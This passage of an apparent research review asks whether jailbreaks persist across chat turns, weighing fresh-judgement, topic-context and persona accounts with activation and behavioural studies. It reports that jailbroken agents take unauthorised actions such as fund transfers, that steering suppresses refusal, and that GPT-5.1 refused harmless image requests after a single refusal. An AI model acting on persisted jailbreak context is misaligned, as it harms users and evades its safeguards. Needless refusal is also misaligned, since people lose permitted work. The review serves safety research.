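Simhi and colleagues also recorded the models' activations at the first token of each reply, at 85% of the model's depth, and averaged them separately over refusals and compliant answers. The angle between the two averages ranged from 34 to 67 degrees, compared with 6 to 14 degrees between the averages for true and false answers.

Across the three models and six question sets, larger angles tended to occur with higher traces (a rank correlation of 0.78). The researchers call this a "geometric trap", in which a wide gap between the two states makes it harder for the model to move from one to the other.

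The researchers' own shuffled conversations are strong evidence against the idea that a wide angle is enough to trap a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the angle on SORRY-Bench was 66.5 degrees with similar neighbours and 69.0 degrees after shuffling. The angles in the other models also barely changed, yet the average traces fell almost to 1. The researchers measured the angle at the first word of the reply, so it may mostly reflect the difference between the opening words of a refusal and those of an answer.

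A second measurement is more relevant to whether the signal resets. When a model switched from refusing to complying or back, the researchers calculated how far its activations had rotated, as a share of the full angle between the two averages. A value of 1 means a complete switch, and a rotation of 40 degrees out of a full 50 gives 0.8.

| Switch | Similar questions | Shuffled questions |
|---|---|---|
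| Refusing to complying, SORRY-Bench | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Complying to refusing, SORRY-Bench | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Refusing to complying, Do-Not-Answer | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Complying to refusing, Do-Not-Answer | 0.74 | 0.97 |

After an unrelated question, the activations rotated almost completely, so the previous state left little trace on this measure. This is the closest thing to internal evidence that the model resets on a new topic. But the measurement includes only turns where the model switched, so it would miss any turn where an earlier compliant answer kept the model from refusing. The researchers also took the reading after the model had begun its reply, so it could miss a weakened signal at the end of the user's message, where that signal could still influence the decision.

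The smaller rotations with similar questions may not come from the conversation history either. Similar questions that get different answers are probably borderline cases, and their activations might lie between the two averages even in fresh conversations.

### Internal readings after a jailbreak, on the same task

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, took internal measurements after a jailbreak, but while the model was still working on the same task. They studied eight open models acting as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. They paused each task just before a possible unauthorised action, such as a transfer of funds. They left the jailbreak prompt in the history in half of the cases and replaced it with a harmless equivalent in the other half, keeping the rest of the conversation.

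The agent then received a reminder to review the remaining work, either on its own or with a reminder to also check safety and permissions. Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action after both reminders in 85.7% of cases, while the newer Qwen3.6-27B did so in only 1.0%. These figures combine histories with and without the jailbreak prompt, so they can't show how much of the behaviour the prompt caused.

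To find where the safety reminder took effect, the researchers copied the last token's activation from the run with the safety reminder into the run with the neutral one, one layer at a time. The model's next-token predictions changed most when they replaced the activation in the final layers. Replacing an activation closer to the output naturally affects it more, but in most settings the replacement also made the agents' next tool call match the one in the safety run more often than random changes of the same size did.

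For each task, Wang and colleagues subtracted the replacement's effect without the jailbreak prompt from its effect with the prompt, and used the difference to predict whether the agent would act unsafely despite the safety reminder. The AUROC was 0.70 in Gemma-3-12B and between 0.35 and 0.67 in the other models, although the lowest value is based on only three unsafe cases. The jailbreak text may therefore change how some models process a later safety reminder, but the effect predicts their behaviour weakly.

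This measure isn't a projection onto the refusal or harmfulness direction, and the agent never moves on to an unrelated request. But swapping only the jailbreak prompt is a good control, because the later turns stay the same.

### Behaviour in newer models

A history of harmful actions alone had no visible effect on some more recent commercial models. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models a record of three harmful actions and asked them to choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. In one scenario, the record describes someone who bought a leaked exam and used it to study. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe option in 100 scenarios.

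Adding one sentence that told the models to stay consistent with the earlier strategy raised their rates to between 91% and 98%. When the same sentence followed three safe actions, every model's rate was 8% or below. The large effect therefore required both the harmful history and an instruction to continue it. This is consistent with the idea that jailbreaks carry over more when they contain a general instruction.

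Other models were less resistant without the added sentence: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe option in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. The order of the options accounted for some of this, since rearranging them lowered Gemini's rate to 47%. Rodríguez Salgado doesn't report how these models chose after a safe history without the sentence, so it is unclear how much the harmful record influenced them. The study also doesn't test whether a jailbreak weakens refusal of an unrelated request, because no jailbreak took place and each choice continued the same story.

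One paper, *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026), reports refusal itself spreading to unrelated requests. DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph of a room to ChatGPT, which identified itself as GPT-5.1, and asked it to remove the text. ChatGPT refused, and also refused to create a similar picture. In 30 such conversations, it then refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests, including a coffee cup on a table and an abstract pattern. In ten conversations without the photograph, it fulfilled the same requests all 40 times.

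ChatGPT still wrote a Python function whenever DeVilling asked for one in those conversations. The model may have become more likely to refuse only image requests, or a separate filter may have checked the whole conversation before allowing an image. The web interface doesn't show which component refused. The control conversations had neither the photograph nor the refused request, so the photograph alone could have triggered the later refusals.

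## Is a lasting persona at work, or a fresh judgement of each message?

On the current evidence, a chat model mostly judges each message afresh, and recent messages on the same topic influence that judgement most. A lasting persona may also influence its judgement when a jailbreak tells the model to play a role. There is little evidence that answering one harmful request creates such a persona.

Three explanations make different predictions about the question on forging a prescription, asked after the phishing email:

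- **Fresh judgement:** earlier turns make little difference, so both signals reset with each new message.
- **Context tied to topic:** the phishing email makes the model more willing to write another one, but its influence ends when the subject changes.
- **Lasting persona:** the model infers from the email that it is playing a permissive character, and such a character would probably help with prescriptions too.

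| Explanation | Refusal signal, second phishing request | Refusal signal, forged prescription | Harm signal, forged prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh judgement | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Context tied to topic | Low | Normal | Normal |
| Lasting persona | Low | Low | Probably normal |

A permissive character can know that a request is harmful and help anyway, so a persona could explain the model's compliance even if the harm signal is no weaker. Role-play jailbreaks show a similar pattern, weakening refusal but leaving most of the harm signal in place. A transformer keeps no hidden state between turns, so it would have to infer the persona again from the text each time.

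The idea of a lasting persona comes from a wider view of language models, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. That could explain why training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a desire to harm people, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. But the insecure-code result comes from training, which changes the model's weights, and a conversation doesn't change them.

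### Inferring a character from one answer

The persona explanation has a natural Bayesian form. Suppose the model could be playing either an ordinary assistant or a permissive character. Each reply in the conversation changes the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(\text{permissive} \mid \text{reply})}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid \text{reply})} = \frac{P(\text{permissive})}{P(\text{ordinary})} \times \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{permissive})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{ordinary})}$$

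In an invented example, the odds that the model is playing the permissive character start at 1 to 99. That character answers 90% of harmful requests, and the ordinary assistant answers 3%. A compliant answer is therefore 30 times as likely from the permissive character (0.90/0.03), so writing the phishing email raises the odds to 30 to 99. If the model then refuses the prescription question, the odds fall by a factor of about 9.7, the ratio of the two refusal rates (0.97/0.10).

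| Conversation so far | Odds on the permissive character | Probability | Chance of refusing the next harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 99 | 1% | 96% |
| One compliant answer | 30 to 99 | 23% | 77% |
| One compliant answer, then a refusal | 3.1 to 99 | 3% | 94% |

The model would still refuse most harmful requests after a single compliant answer. If it complied a second time instead of refusing, the probability of the permissive character would rise to 90% and the chance of refusal would fall to 19%.

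How much a compliant answer reveals about the persona also depends on the jailbreak. If an attack disguises the request as harmless code, even the ordinary assistant might answer it 60% of the time. The answer would then be only 1.5 times as likely from the permissive character as from the ordinary assistant, and seeing it would raise the probability of the permissive character from 1% to about 1.5%. The persona explanation therefore predicts less carry-over from a disguised request than from an undisguised one that the model answered. Marks and colleagues describe a similar effect in training, where insecure code no longer made models broadly misaligned if the prompt had explicitly asked for it.

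In this simple version, the order of the replies doesn't matter, so a refusal followed by a compliant answer gives the same odds as the reverse. Real models don't behave this way. Chen and colleagues found that a refusal in the middle of an attack lowered its success much more than one at the start. A realistic version would have to give recent turns more weight, which would bring it closer to a fresh judgement of each message.

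### How quickly examples add up

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested a Bayesian account on prompts with up to 128 examples. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five sets of questions, each matched to a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. The questions ask whether the model would say a given statement. The examples all gave the persona's answer, and the researchers measured how likely the model was to answer the next question the same way.

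They also steered the model towards or away from the persona by adding a direction to its activations. Their formula for the log odds on the persona is

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of the steering. The constant $b$ gives the starting odds, and $a$ and $\gamma$ set how much steering and examples matter. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

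With no steering, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the persona's probability is 2% before any examples and 5% after one. It reaches 50% after 16 examples and 98% after 64. The log odds rise smoothly, but the behaviour changes quickly around 16 examples. One phishing email would therefore have little effect, but a many-shot attack could eventually change the model's answers completely.

The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Its predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

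The experiments are good evidence about how examples accumulate, but much weaker evidence for a persona. Bigelow and colleagues found similar curves in a task where the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. That task involves no character, so the same mathematics also describes a model that picks up a pattern from examples. The next question always came from the same set as the examples, so the experiments don't test whether the effect carries over to an unrelated request. Because every example fit the persona, they also don't show what effect a refusal would have.

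### Is the way back harder?

Some writers expect a bad persona to persist because they think a model can switch to a bad character more easily than it can switch back. The best-known version of this argument is *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which Nardo published in March 2023 and named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo describes a chatbot as a mixture of a well-behaved character and a badly behaved one that may be pretending to be good. A single bad reply rules out the good character, who would never give it, but a good reply leaves both possible because the bad character could be pretending. Nardo therefore expects a chatbot to be more likely to turn bad the longer a conversation runs, and to stay bad once it does.

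*thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a later post, separates the claim that models do not easily switch back from the idea that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. The idea about training could be true even if models switch back easily, and *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a formal mechanism for it.

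Readers of the original post objected to the mathematics. Suppose the good character always gives good replies, the bad one gives them half the time, and the two start out equally likely. Each good reply doubles the odds that the character is the good one. After ten good replies in a row, the probability of the bad character is 1 in 1,025. The chance that a bad reply ever appears is at most 50%, however long the conversation lasts.

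Other readers replied that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If it could see only the last ten replies, the probability of the bad character would never fall below 1 in 1,025, so a switch would eventually happen. Nardo agreed that this limit favours bad characters but conceded that the switch is not inevitable. The limit matters much less in current models, which can often read hundreds of replies at once. After 100 good replies, the probability would be about 1 in 10³⁰.

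The one-way switch also depends on the good character never giving a bad reply. In the earlier example, the ordinary assistant answered 3% of harmful requests, and one refusal undid most of the effect of the phishing email. Jailbreaks work by getting an ordinary assistant to answer harmful requests, so a harmful answer shouldn't rule out the ordinary assistant.

Nardo's evidence for the one-way switch was published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude and never became polite again. But people are more likely to publish conversations that go badly, and some users may have stopped soon after the chatbot turned rude. The argument is also hard to test from behaviour alone, because its supporters can interpret any later refusal as the bad character pretending.

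Controlled experiments have found that models return to their usual behaviour. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and a vampire, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. At first the models were more likely to answer unsafe questions in these roles than without them. As the conversations went on, the models kept to their characters less, and refusals rose towards the level of a model with no role. The role instruction stayed in the system prompt throughout, and the conversations fitted within the models' context windows, so the change didn't happen simply because the instruction had been cut off.

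These conversations consisted of interview questions or ordinary tasks, so we can't tell from them whether a character would fade after repeated harmful answers. A persona can also last long without a jailbreak. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that some of 23 recent models drifted from their usual assistant style in long coding sessions, and that replacing the history with a summary didn't reliably reset them. But inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual style. This recovery is hard to reconcile with a one-way switch of persona, although the study measured style and identity more than refusal.

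### Position on the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* measured persona from the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies that fitted the role. They also averaged the activations over replies in the model's usual persona. The axis is the average for the usual persona minus the average across the roles that the model fully adopted. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its usual persona.

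Other language models then acted as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each model had 100 conversations with each simulated user on each of four subjects. The projections stayed near their usual range during coding and writing help. They fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI systems are self-aware, even though nobody was attempting a jailbreak.

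To find out what caused these movements, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages for each model into embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. They then used regression to predict from each message the projection of the next reply and how much the projection changed from the previous reply. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection (measured by $R^2$) but only about 10% of the variation in the change.

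The researchers conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If each message pushed the model a set distance from where it was, the message should have predicted the change in position much better than it did. This is the most direct evidence that a model's persona doesn't simply build up from turn to turn.

However, as the researchers point out, the messages depend on the conversation. A message from late in an emotional conversation reveals the topic and much of what came before. If a persona had built up over ten turns, the latest message could still predict it. The regression also didn't include the previous position as a second predictor, and most conversations stayed on one subject, so the regression can't separate a fresh judgement of each message from context tied to the topic.

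Another experiment tested whether giving the model a role affects its answer to a later harmful request. The first turn combined one of the 275 roles with one of ten harmless questions, and the second turn contained one of 440 harmful questions unrelated to the first. The further the first reply was from the model's usual persona, the more often the model gave a harmful answer in the second turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But these correlations account for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The kind of character also mattered. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the usual persona, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

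The role instruction stayed in the conversation during the second turn, so the model didn't have to infer a character from its own reply, and the first question was harmless. The experiment therefore shows that an assigned role can affect an unrelated request, but it doesn't test whether a harmful answer has the same effect.

Assigned roles can weaken refusal. Models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when a jailbreak gave them a persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a jailbreak. Keeping the activations within their usual range along the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with little or no loss of ability.

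In the conversation where harmless requests brought Qwen back to its usual range, the next harmful question was about getting a fake passport. Qwen refused it in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. If the harmless requests had fully reset Qwen, it should have refused almost every time, and if the persona had persisted, it should have almost never refused. The jailbreak, which assigned Qwen the role of an information broker, was still in the conversation and may explain why Qwen answered in the other half of the runs.

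### Why refusal and a persona can coexist

The Assistant Axis and the refusal direction are distinct. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that the cosine similarity between them was −0.118 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5-7B. A model could therefore return to its usual position on the axis while its refusal signal stayed low, or the reverse.

A persona can also be present while the model still refuses plain harmful requests. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a model told to play an evil character complied with none of the harmful requests. Steering along one direction raised compliance to 95%, compared with 45% for the ordinary assistant persona under the same steering. The evil character had evidently affected the model, although the refusals initially hid the effect. A refusal of the prescription question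 would therefore be weak evidence that no persona remained after the phishing email.

Another reason is that, in the Bayesian example, a model that gives the permissive character a 23% probability still refuses 77% of harmful requests. The inferred character might also be narrower than "someone who answers anything". A model that has written a phishing email could be playing a fraudster who knows nothing about prescriptions, or a security trainer who would refuse to forge a prescription.

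A strong refusal signal doesn't rule out a persona. Zhong and Li extracted a direction for a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the replies were incoherent or only partly harmful. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 barely restored refusal, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 brought refusals back to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal but the persona keeps it from affecting the reply.

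The researchers' strongest-looking evidence is less informative than it seems. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, but they had just added it at that layer, so the removal mostly cancelled their own intervention. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because they only added it two layers later. The experiment shows that an added persona vector can suppress refusal, but not that a persona inferred from a conversation does the same.

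### Comparing the three explanations

Fresh judgement of each message explains most of the model's behaviour on unrelated requests. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, the previous answer had only a small effect on refusal. But earlier text still has some effect. Editing a refusal into the conversation history lowers compliance even when the final message stays the same.

Context tied to topic explains why that effect is larger when neighbouring questions are similar. It also fits Lampinen and colleagues' probe readings, which reversed on a conversation's own topic but mostly stayed the same on general facts. It doesn't explain why AutoDAN attacks carried over to unrelated questions more than GCG attacks did in Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B.

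A persona could explain that difference, but so could the general instructions in many AutoDAN prompts, which is a simpler explanation because it needs no inferred character. Rodríguez Salgado's tests of newer models give some reason to prefer it. Several of the models continued a record of harmful actions only when an instruction told them to stay consistent. If they readily inferred a character from past behaviour, the record alone should have had some effect.

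A lasting persona is a more plausible result of a role-play jailbreak than of one that assigns no role, such as a request disguised as code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal feature that makes a model answer like a comically evil character when researchers activate it artificially. The feature was more active on jailbreaks that assign a persona than on other jailbreaks, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.93.

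The best evidence for an inferred persona comes from successful GCG attacks, which assign no role. After such an attack, Llama 2 7B, for example, answered more unrelated harmful questions than when asked them plainly. The model may have inferred a permissive character from its harmful answer, or it may have continued a pattern of answering. The attack's suffix also stayed in the conversation and could have directly weakened refusal of the second question.
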